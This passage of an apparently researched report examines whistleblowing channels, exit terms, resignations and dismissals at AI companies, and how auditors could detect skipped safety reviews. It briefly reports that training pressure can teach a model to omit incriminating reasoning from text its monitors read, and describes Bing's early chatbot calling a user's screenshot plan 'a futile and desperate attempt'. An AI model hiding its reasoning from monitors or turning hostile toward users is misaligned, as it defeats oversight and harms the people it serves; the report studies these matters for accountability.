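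When the compliance team does escalate a concern, the recipient may again be judging its own work. The Safety Advisory Group would be a good recipient for a complaint that product staff gave it an outdated test result. The board's committee would be a better recipient for a complaint that the group had rushed its own review, but the compliance team decides where the complaint goes.

OpenAI's treatment of anonymous reporters is more reassuring. The company says it cannot see technical data that might identify an anonymous user of the Integrity Line, and investigators can send that person questions through the line. The tester could therefore point out the wrong version number without giving a name. Staff may also report to outside authorities at any time without telling OpenAI, and the policy mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for failures to comply with SB 53. They still may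 not reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment, rates the expanded policy as the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the previous, three-page version and found that the new one addresses 8 of them at least partly, though OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy. The remaining gaps AIWI identified include the lack of an appeal for someone who disagrees with the outcome of their report, a separate route for reporting misconduct by senior leaders, and a commitment to report regularly to the board. OpenAI may do some of these things in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report an executive has to rely on the written policy.

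### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have made public

At the other large developers, outsiders can learn little about what happens to a report after the first step. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found in late 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no public whistleblowing policy. AIWI still listed all three companies' policies as unpublished in January 2026.

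Google's general code of conduct lists where staff can raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Google gave the institute more detail in a survey, including how it investigates reports and how long this takes, but an employee comparing employers cannot read the underlying policy. AIWI notes that Google ranked among the bottom three in an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands. That evaluation covered Google as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how DeepMind would handle a report about a safety test.

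Meta has a public web page for its integrity line. Its code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", which the institute could not find. Transformer asked Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, whether they would publish policies for AI whistleblowers, but neither replied.

xAI has stated that its employees can raise concerns with government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". The Larkfield tester would struggle to fit a missing test into that phrase, since the model may be harmless and nobody knows. xAI also told the institute that it has someone in charge of whistleblowing and that investigations are independent, though it has not published the rules behind either claim.

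Some of these systems may be better than the published ones. But outsiders who cannot read them cannot tell whether the person who approves a release also investigates complaints about it, which is the most important thing to know about a report of a bypass. Staff may not know either, since many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know of or understand their own company's system. One former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken part in training on it. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than most staff, but a company could find out in a week whether its own staff know the system by asking them where they would report a skipped test.

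### Should internal audit receive the reports?

The person who receives a report often has a stake in how it is resolved. Schuett suggests that internal audit could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers because it is independent of management. The auditors could advise the whistleblower on what to do next and take the case to the directors, who could then press executives to act. Because the auditors work for the company, an employee could show them hazardous or secret information that would be reckless to give to a journalist.

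Internal audit would have another advantage in handling reports of bypassed reviews. If it already matches each release to its required tests, it could check the tester's claim against the version records almost immediately. It might also notice that three vague reports from different teams concern the same release.

Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit and that it has drawbacks. Researchers and executives may find the auditors annoying, and releases may take longer. He estimates that if auditors had found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4, fixing them could have added weeks or months to the six months the company spent on safety work before the release. Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence a formally independent team. Few people know both auditing and AI, so a company might have to train accountants to read safety evaluations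 or AI specialists to audit.

If internal audit receives hotline reports, it can no longer give the board an independent opinion on how well the company handles them. Someone else would have to check, such as the outside firm that carries out Anthropic's yearly procedural review.

A less demanding arrangement would leave the compliance team in charge and send internal audit a copy of every report about a release. The auditors would compare the reports with the list of releases, reopen cases that the compliance team closed too quickly, and take over when the usual investigator had approved the model. The company would still need an internal audit team with some standing, which many AI companies appear to lack. More people would also see each report, so the copy should leave out the reporter's name unless the reporter agrees to share it.

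### How to test a hotline

Even a well-written policy may work badly in practice. An auditor can test this by filing dummy reports through the same channels that staff use, after a board member approves the exercise. Ideally, the reports concern a real release whose files the auditor has already examined, so that the auditor knows the right answer and can see whether the investigators reach it. The reports should not accuse a named colleague, and the auditor should reveal the test before anyone faces a difficult interview.

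A few dummy reports can test the weak points described above:

- A report claims that a test is missing when the register contains a valid exception. Do the investigators check the register?
- An informal question describes an obvious bypass. Does the recipient advise the employee to make a formal report?
- A report concerns a release that the usual investigator approved. Does the case move to someone else?
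- An anonymous report leaves out the version number. Does anyone write back to ask for it?

A company that mishandles one report in five would still pass a single test 80% of the time, so one successful test proves very little. Five dummy reports would have a 67% chance of revealing at least one failure (1 − 0.8⁵), and ten would have an 89% chance. Sending too many, however, would waste investigators' time and might lead them to suspect that real reports are tests.

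Dummy reports show how a company treats reports once they arrive. The auditor needs the company's records to learn how it has treated real reports and the people who made them. AIWI recommends that companies track measures including the number of reports received and resolved, the share that are anonymous and how many reporters later leave the company. The table lists four useful measures and how each can mislead.

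| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | Days between each report and the first answer from a person | An average that leaves out unanswered reports can make a bad hotline look fast |
| Share substantiated | Confirmed reports divided by all closed reports | A low share may reflect weak reports or dismissive investigators, and a high one may mean that staff report only when they have proof |
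| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports divided by all reports | A rise may reflect growing fear, or new trust in the hotline among people who used to say nothing |
| Outcomes for reporters | Departures, pay and promotions over the next year, compared with similar colleagues | With five reporters, a single departure is 20%, and anonymous reporters drop out of the count |

The time to first reply is the easiest measure to judge because a company can set a target for it. OpenAI's two business days for misconduct reports would also be a reasonable target for reports of bypassed reviews, since a model may be only days from release. An automatic message should not count as a reply. If eight of ten reporters hear back within a day and the other two never do, the auditor should report both facts rather than an average of one day.

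The share of reports substantiated is more useful when someone checks the dismissals. An auditor could give a random sample of closed cases to a second reviewer who had no part in them. At Larkfield, that reviewer would check the version number on the safeguards report. The auditor could also compare cases where the investigator had approved the release with cases where they had not. Conflicts of interest might explain a much lower share of substantiated reports in the first group, although an AI company may have too few cases to tell.

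What happens to people after they report matters because retaliation can be subtle. One insider told AIWI to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A reporter who keeps the same job but is no longer invited to launch meetings would not appear in a count of dismissals. OpenAI may check on reporters 30 to 45 days after some cases close, such as those involving harassment or retaliation, but its policy does not list AI safety concerns among the examples. A bonus decision or a reorganisation may come much later, so a check after a year would catch more retaliation.

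### Why few reports may be a bad sign

The number of internal reports depends on how many problems staff notice and how willing they are to report them, so executives who present a small number as good news may be wrong. Suppose staff at one company notice 10 problems and report 8, while staff at another notice 40 and report 4. Leaders at the second company receive half as many reports but have not heard about 36 problems, compared with 2 at the first.

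In a 2020 study that AIWI cites, Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. As with ACFE's figures on hotlines, this may be because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws. But if a large number of reports were mainly a sign of serious misconduct, we would expect the opposite.

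Staff may have good reason to hesitate before reporting internally. AIWI reports that three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the SEC had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisation. In its article on Anthropic's policy, AIWI adds that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. If three-quarters of all whistleblowers start internally, these figures would make people who do so about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who go straight to the regulator. This estimate is very rough because the two percentages describe different groups. A higher risk is still plausible, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it does not know about, and it is most certain to know about a report made internally.

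Few counts of internal reports at AI companies are available, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report, which argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

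A count of zero reports is more reassuring if staff readily report what they notice. Suppose employees had noticed three relevant breaches, and each had a one in three chance of leading to a report, as in the invented example of 20 reports from 60 known bypasses. The chance of receiving no reports would be (2/3)³, or about 30%. It would be 73% if staff reported one breach in ten, and less than 1% if they reported eight in ten. In that last case, a count of zero would be strong evidence that they had not noticed three breaches. Anthropic's answer also covers only sabotage, so staff could have reported other problems, such as one with a biological weapons test.

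METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, then got permission to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published the review, METR had managed to interview only one employee, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's.

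A follow-up question from METR was more productive. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text that its monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. This was a mistaken assessment, not a bypass, and perhaps no employee had noticed it. Anthropic had received no internal reports on the subject, and the mistake came to light because an outsider asked a specific question.

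## What departing staff have said and what they were free to say

People who leave an AI company have less to fear from it because it can no longer deny them a promotion or take them off a project. But they can also prove less, because they lose access to its files on their last day and the confidentiality agreement they signed on joining usually stays in force. Between May 2024 and October 2026, at least seven people publicly warned about AI when they left OpenAI or Anthropic. In the published accounts of these warnings, none of them claims that the company skipped a required review of a named model.

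### What changes on the last day

Suppose the Larkfield tester resigns three months after the launch of L3. Before leaving, the tester could have opened the safeguards report, noticed the wrong version number and told an investigator where to find the file. Afterwards, the tester can only describe a cleared week and a cancelled test. An auditor with access to the files could still confirm the story quickly, because it identifies the release and the test, but a journalist without that access would have a much harder time.

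Former employees also stop hearing what happens at the company after they leave. If Larkfield ran the missing test a month after the tester left, the tester might keep telling people that nobody ever ran it. The late test would not undo the bypass, but the company could embarrass the tester by producing a result.

A company keeps some power over its staff after they leave. They may own shares that they can sell only with its cooperation, or hope to work for one of its few competitors or partners. Confidentiality agreements probably limit the evidence most, because they restrict details more than opinions. A former employee can usually call a company reckless without revealing a secret. But an auditor needs details, for example that testers got three days instead of ten for a cyberattack test on a particular model, and the former employee couldn't report that without disclosing an internal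 schedule.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI also restricted the opinions departing staff could express. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes the agreement that the company pressed them to sign. Those who signed could never publicly criticise OpenAI, do anything that might harm its finances or reputation, or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, the stock they had already earned by staying long enough. OpenAI was in effect threatening to take back pay for past work. The practice appears to date from 2017.

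Because the agreement was itself secret, outsiders could not tell why a former employee stayed silent. A researcher who left OpenAI in 2022 and said nothing might have been happy with the company's safety work, or might have signed the agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He had spent two years on its governance and safety teams, mostly working on forecasting. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement because, he said, he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. In May he disclosed that the equity he had given up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

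On May 17, the news site Vox published an investigation of the exit terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known that the company could take back equity. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions. OpenAI told current and former staff in a memo that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo may therefore have lost much less by refusing to sign than he expected, but he could not have known that at the time.

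OpenAI also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from it unless the clause was mutual. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a post that AIWI cites, and five have publicly confirmed their release. Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. One of its founders said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones.

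These changes left confidentiality agreements in place. Kokotajlo said he was "still not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed when he joined. He later helped organise the 2024 right-to-warn letter, and other insiders complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees elsewhere may know even less about what they are allowed to say. AIWI reports that in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, only Anthropic got full marks for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing, while Meta and xAI scored zero.

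### Seven resignation statements

The kind of claim a resignation statement makes is what matters most to an auditor. The table sorts seven statements into three classes. A "skipped review" claim identifies a model and a required step that nobody carried out properly. A "weak process" claim is that the company's safety work in general is rushed, underfunded or careless. A "strategy or technology" claim is that the company is pursuing the wrong goals or that AI itself is too dangerous, which could be true even if the company follows all its rules.

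| Who left, and when they spoke | Known access to reviews | Main claim | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-led long-term safety research; another team tracked catastrophic risks from new models | Safety processes came second to products | Weak process |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Advised on readiness for very capable AI | No company is ready, and neither is the world | Strategy or technology |
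| Steven Adler, OpenAI, January 2025 | Had worked on tests for dangerous abilities | The race to build such systems is a risky gamble | Strategy or technology |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Senior safety researcher | The world faces several connected crises | Strategy or technology |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher, with no publicly known role in reviews | OpenAI is repeating Facebook's mistakes | Strategy or technology |
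| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Researched how to train models | Companies are racing towards systems they may not control | Strategy or technology |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Helped draft the safety framework and oversaw 12 launch reports | The company takes too little care as it rushes from launch to launch | Weak process |

None of the statements is about skipped reviews, two are about weak processes and five are about strategy or technology. Some fit more than one class, and another reader might move one or two of them, but probably not into the skipped-review class.

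Robinson was the best placed of the seven to know about a skipped review. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the essay he published in The Atlantic after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Someone in his position would have had 12 chances to notice a missing test result, as the person who wrote Larkfield's safety report noticed one.

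Robinson criticized OpenAI's reliance on releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted the company to work more like a nuclear power plant. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) explains that this means layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. In the passages the two articles quote, Robinson does not say that OpenAI broke its own rules at any of the 12 launches. A company could run every required test on time and still fall short of his standard.

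OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. There is some evidence for this. Constantin reports that OpenAI cancelled a planned launch that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. So at least one review changed a decision, but this doesn't show whether staff carried out the other reviews properly. An auditor could usefully ask Robinson which of the 12 reports was hardest to complete, and why.

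Leike also complained about processes, and part of his complaint is easy to check. He wrote in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to his team, Superalignment, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people, but Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get enough for its research. Lawfare concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That is a lot to infer from a shortage of computing power, because every team at an AI company probably complains of one. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

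Allocation records could settle whether the team got its 20%. If it didn't, OpenAI broke a research pledge, which is different from bypassing a safety review. A shortage of resources would be more directly relevant if it also affected the teams that test models before release.

Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, so the statement was not an accusation, though it is easily mistaken for one. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI and led a team there. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) says the team worked on policies to help both the company and society prepare. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI was disbanding the team as he left.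 OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

Brundage also said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, and he became more openly critical after leaving. In 2025 he accused OpenAI of "rewriting" the history of how it released GPT-2, an early language model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). This time he was discussing a specific release, but it dated from 2019, before OpenAI had a safety framework to bypass.

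Adler had relevant knowledge from his work on tests for dangerous abilities, but his January 2025 posts on X were mainly about the race between companies. He said he was frightened by the pace of development and that no laboratory had solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue human goals. His comment three months later, when OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, is more useful to an auditor. He pointed out that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that staff had specially trained to do better in risky areas such as bioengineering. The newsletter Obsolete reports that he was happy overall to see the framework updated but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

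Dropping a requirement is not a bypass, because staff no longer have that step to skip. But an auditor who read Adler's comment could check whether OpenAI ran those tests while the old rule was in force. Former employees who remember earlier rules can help auditors this way without revealing anything confidential, since both versions of the framework are public.

The February 2026 departures were less alike than the headlines suggested. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week and described ethical concerns as the common thread, though it noted that their exact reasons varied. Sharma's two-page letter described a world "in peril" from connected crises. In a New York Times resignation essay described in 10News' *AI safety shake-up*, Hitzig objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Both subjects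 are serious, but neither would help an auditor choose which release to examine.

Coxon reached by far the largest audience. His posts drew 100 million views, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because competitors would be less careful.

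Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported some of this. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. These posts are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but they have no bearing on whether anyone skipped a test.

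Officials do not always make this distinction. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the New York City Council's speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, and Coxon was due to appear at her request. But Coxon's warning is mainly about a danger the companies acknowledge, not about wrongdoing. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for the industry to slow down.

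### Why nobody named a skipped review

The obvious explanation is that these seven people didn't know of one. Most of them worked on research or policy, and even people close to the safety work may see only part of it. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them.

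Non-disparagement agreements are a less likely explanation. Leike posted his criticism on the day Vox published its investigation, and the other six spoke after OpenAI and Anthropic had said they were dropping the clauses. They were also willing to criticise their former employers. Confidentiality agreements could still have kept them from giving details.

Some departing staff may also have chosen not to mention bypassed reviews. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may not want to devote a resignation letter to a five-day test that a product team cancelled, particularly if the model turned out to be harmless. Others may have reported a bypassed review internally and considered the matter closed.

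The empty first class is only weak evidence that companies carry out their reviews faithfully. Suppose one of these companies did bypass a review, and each of the seven people had a 20% chance of knowing about it and, if they knew, a 25% chance of mentioning it in public. Each would then have a 5% chance of exposing the bypass, and the chance that all seven would say nothing about it is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. This calculation is rough because the real percentages are unknown and it treats the seven as independent, although people from the same company may know the same things.

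### When the company ends the job

Dismissals are harder to interpret than resignations. A dismissed employee has a reason to say they were punished for speaking up, and a company that did retaliate has a reason to give another explanation. Privacy and legal risk also limit what companies say about individual staff, so the public may never see the best evidence for either side.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its product policy team. Beiermeister had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation Beiermeister called absolutely false. OpenAI said the departure was unrelated to any issue Beiermeister had raised at work. Public information doesn't settle the dispute,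 and objecting to a product is different from reporting a bypassed review. An investigator would want to know when the discrimination complaint arrived, who decided on the dismissal and whether that person had argued with Beiermeister about the product.

More is known about the three OpenAI safety researchers whose dismissals became public on October 1, 2026, all of whom had relevant access. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during its investigation of an incident with OpenAI's AI agents. Mikita Balesni had worked on that investigation and on tests of whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jasmine Wang had co-led the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

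OpenAI said that the dismissed safety researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. OpenAI said in a later statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

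Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. In a separate post, Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. Wang said the reason given to her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The researchers say she had received access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. They say she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

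Several of these claims would be easy to check from inside OpenAI. Wang's requests to the IT department and her message to the executive should have dates. Balesni says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents, so the investigator could read both the messages and the documents. Korbak's case is harder to check. The researchers themselves write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation. If the rules were unwritten, both OpenAI and Korbak would struggle to prove whether he followed them.

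*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two others (2026), treats the timing of the dismissals as telling. Less than three weeks earlier, Altman had called it a great idea to give independent evaluators employee-like access. His remark makes the dismissals awkward for OpenAI but doesn't prove retaliation, because a company can favour sharing information with evaluators and still insist that staff follow a procedure. It would be stronger evidence of retaliation if colleagues had shared similar material in the same way and kept their jobs, but only OpenAI has the records to check this.

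In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, to avoid changes that make its models' reasoning harder to monitor and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They do not allege that the company skipped a required review, and their concerns belong mostly with the claims about weak processes.

The dismissals may do the most damage to future reporting. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned publicly that people who raise concerns "could be next". OpenAI rejects that reading, but employees deciding whether to report something will act on what they believe happened. The three had asked OpenAI to write down what staff may tell an outside evaluator. Doing so could reduce the fear without requiring the company to discuss individual cases.

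### Turnover as a warning sign

Several departures from one safety team might be better evidence of bypassed reviews than any single statement. If a company regularly overruled its testers, some of them would presumably leave, and an auditor could count the departures even if nobody explained them. Companies already have records of who left, and an employee can't breach a confidentiality agreement just by resigning.

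Many of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported in August that, by Kokotajlo's estimate, about half of the researchers working on the safety of future AGI had gone. It named eight of them, in addition to Leike and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he was partly counting from outside the company, and the total depends on whom he counted as a safety researcher. Even so, losing about half a team that quickly usually suggests that something is wrong.

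But there are many reasons for people to leave, or appear to leave, a safety team:

- Competitors hire them. In January 2026, for instance, three founding team members of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- The company reorganises. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes how OpenAI moved all seven members of one team to other jobs.
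- Managers want different work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's head of preparedness, became an intern on a healthcare team in 2025 because he missed hands-on work, according to Obsolete.
- People become rich. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which may keep some staff until the sale and let others retire after it.
- They disagree with the company's strategy, as most of the seven did, without having seen anyone break a rule.

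Departures can also cluster by chance. Suppose a team has 12 members, each with a 5% chance of leaving in any quarter, or roughly 20% a year. The chance that three or more leave in the same quarter is about 2%. If an auditor watches ten such teams for a year, or 40 team-quarters, the chance of seeing at least one such cluster is about 55%. This assumes that people decide independently, but friends often leave together, so harmless clusters would be even more common.

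A cluster should therefore raise an auditor's suspicion only a little. If the auditor had thought there was a 10% chance of a bypass, and a bypass would make a cluster twice as likely, seeing one would raise that chance to about 18%. That could justify looking at the team's recent releases first, but it would not support a finding that a review was bypassed.

The auditor could learn more from resignations by comparing the safety team with other research teams at the same company, which face the same recruiters and own the same kind of shares. Timing also matters, because three resignations in the month after a disputed launch are more suspicious than three in the month after bonuses arrive. Internal transfers should count too, since a tester who asks to move to another team may have the same reason as one who resigns. OpenAI replaced Candela's predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, without a public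 announcement, so outsiders who count only resignations will miss some important changes.

### What an exit interview should ask

The cheapest way to find out why someone left is to ask. A human resources department that asks "Do you have any concerns about safety?" will probably get an answer much like the public statements, about culture, speed or the future of humanity. An auditor needs answers about particular releases, so the interviewer should bring a list of those the person worked on, with the steps that the safety framework required for each. The questions could be as follows:

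- Which of these steps were you supposed to carry out or rely on?
- Did anyone cancel, shorten or postpone one of them? Who told you, and roughly when?
- Did anyone approve an exception? How do you know?
- Which version of the model did you test, and was it the version that customers got?
- Did a safety report include any sentence that you would not have signed?
- Whom did you tell about any of this, and what happened next?
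- Who else was there, and which records should exist?
- Is there anything you believe an agreement forbids you to discuss with us?

The Larkfield tester would answer the second question by naming the head of product and giving a date in the week of the launch. The tester might not be able to answer the third, in which case the auditor would ask the chief safety officer. The fourth question could expose the bypass even if the tester had left before the launch and never heard about the cancelled test, because the auditor could compare the answer with the version that shipped.

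Someone outside the employee's chain of command, such as an internal auditor or an outside firm, should conduct the interview. It should take place after the employee gives notice but before the company closes their accounts, so that they can point to the right files. They should not take copies, because doing so could breach their contract and give the company grounds to attack their credibility. The company should also confirm in writing that the answers will not affect equity, references or severance pay, since Kokotajlo's experience gives employees good reason to want a written promise.

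The interviewer should put the same questions to everyone who leaves or transfers, including people who seem content. If only unhappy employees were interviewed, managers could guess who had complained. Dismissed staff need an interview too, though they may already have lost their access. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building after OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him. In such cases an auditor should contact the former employee within days and, on their behalf, check their answers against the files.

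Some people will still answer no to every question because they want a reference or a quiet last week. A second call six months later takes little effort, and by then they may have a new job and less reason to be careful.

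## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and two reviews said to have been skipped or rushed

Other insiders have made more specific allegations than the seven who resigned. They allege that Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board had approved it, and that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into a single week. The India test probably bypassed the board's review. OpenAI did rush the GPT-4o tests, but it may not have broken its own rules. Daniel Kokotajlo made the India allegation public on the day he and twelve others published an open letter about the right to speak out. In the letter, they did not accuse any company of skipping a review.

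### What the signers asked for

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated June 4, 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI. Seven gave their names, and six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The only current employee who signed by name worked at Google DeepMind. AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

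The signers' argument starts from secrecy. AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well their protections work and how serious the risks are. At the time, they had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signers did not think that special forms of corporate governance would make up for that. Without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. But confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the company itself, and ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signers were unregulated. (Later laws have partly changed this.)

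They asked companies to make four commitments. The table compares each with what the largest developers have done since.

| Commitment | Progress | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | OpenAI and Anthropic dropped non-disparagement terms from their standard exit agreements | OpenAI did not release people from mutual agreements. Meta and xAI scored zero for stating that their agreements allow safety whistleblowing |
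| A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous hotlines, and some reports reach the board | The companies' own compliance teams sort the reports, and no large developer appears to offer a route to an independent organisation |
| A culture in which staff can raise concerns openly, even in public, if they protect trade secrets | Two team leaders at Anthropic publicly supported parts of Jacob Coxon's warning in 2026 | The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say their former colleagues are afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputes |
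| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No large developer appears to have agreed to this | OpenAI lets staff reveal trade secrets only in legally protected reports |

Some of this progress came before the letter. In May 2024, after the Vox investigation, OpenAI promised to drop its non-disparagement terms, and it later told senators that it had opened its hotline in March.

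Companies have good reason to resist the commitment on publishing confidential information, because each employee would decide when the other processes had failed. Someone who lost an argument about a launch might sincerely believe the process had failed and publish details that help people misuse a model. But without such a promise, a company can dismiss a report and silence the person who made it. As a compromise, the signers said staff should try an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. They did not define "adequate", so a company and an employee could disagree about whether a hotline qualifies and both cite the letter.

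The letter contains no allegation about a particular model, test or date. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) called the charges thin and suggested that the signers' confidentiality agreements might be the reason. That can't be the whole explanation, since Kokotajlo gave the New York Times a specific example the same day. A simpler explanation is that thirteen people from two companies could support general demands, but few of them would have known about any one test.

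The right-to-warn letter is better evidence about reporting channels than about skipped reviews. Four people at OpenAI signed it anonymously to criticise how the industry treats its critics. An auditor can't use the letter as evidence that anyone skipped a review, because people could have signed it at a company that carried out every review perfectly.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In an October 2023 statement for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) described the control at issue, a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. When a model passed certain capability thresholds, the board was supposed to review it before its first release or later use in products. Microsoft added that the companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

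Users were the first to notice anything. By late November 2022, more than two months before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in the West, testers in India were complaining on the company's own forum about a similar chatbot. Futurism reported this after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the posts, and a Microsoft spokesperson then seemed to confirm that the company had tested the chatbot earlier. Fortune (2023) described an exchange in which a user named Gupta raised the idea of sharing screenshots and the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt". Semafor found it bewildering that Microsoft hadn't caught the more obvious flaws before the launch.

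These users could tell that the chatbot was hostile, but they couldn't know whether a safety board had approved it. It is also unclear whether the version Gupta used ran on GPT-4, so the exchange doesn't prove that an unreviewed model misbehaved.

Kokotajlo made the missing approval public about eighteen months later. According to Platformer's summary of the New York Times article, he said some OpenAI staff believed Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 model into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied it. An auditor who stopped there would have had only a former employee's account of what other people believed and the company's flat denial.

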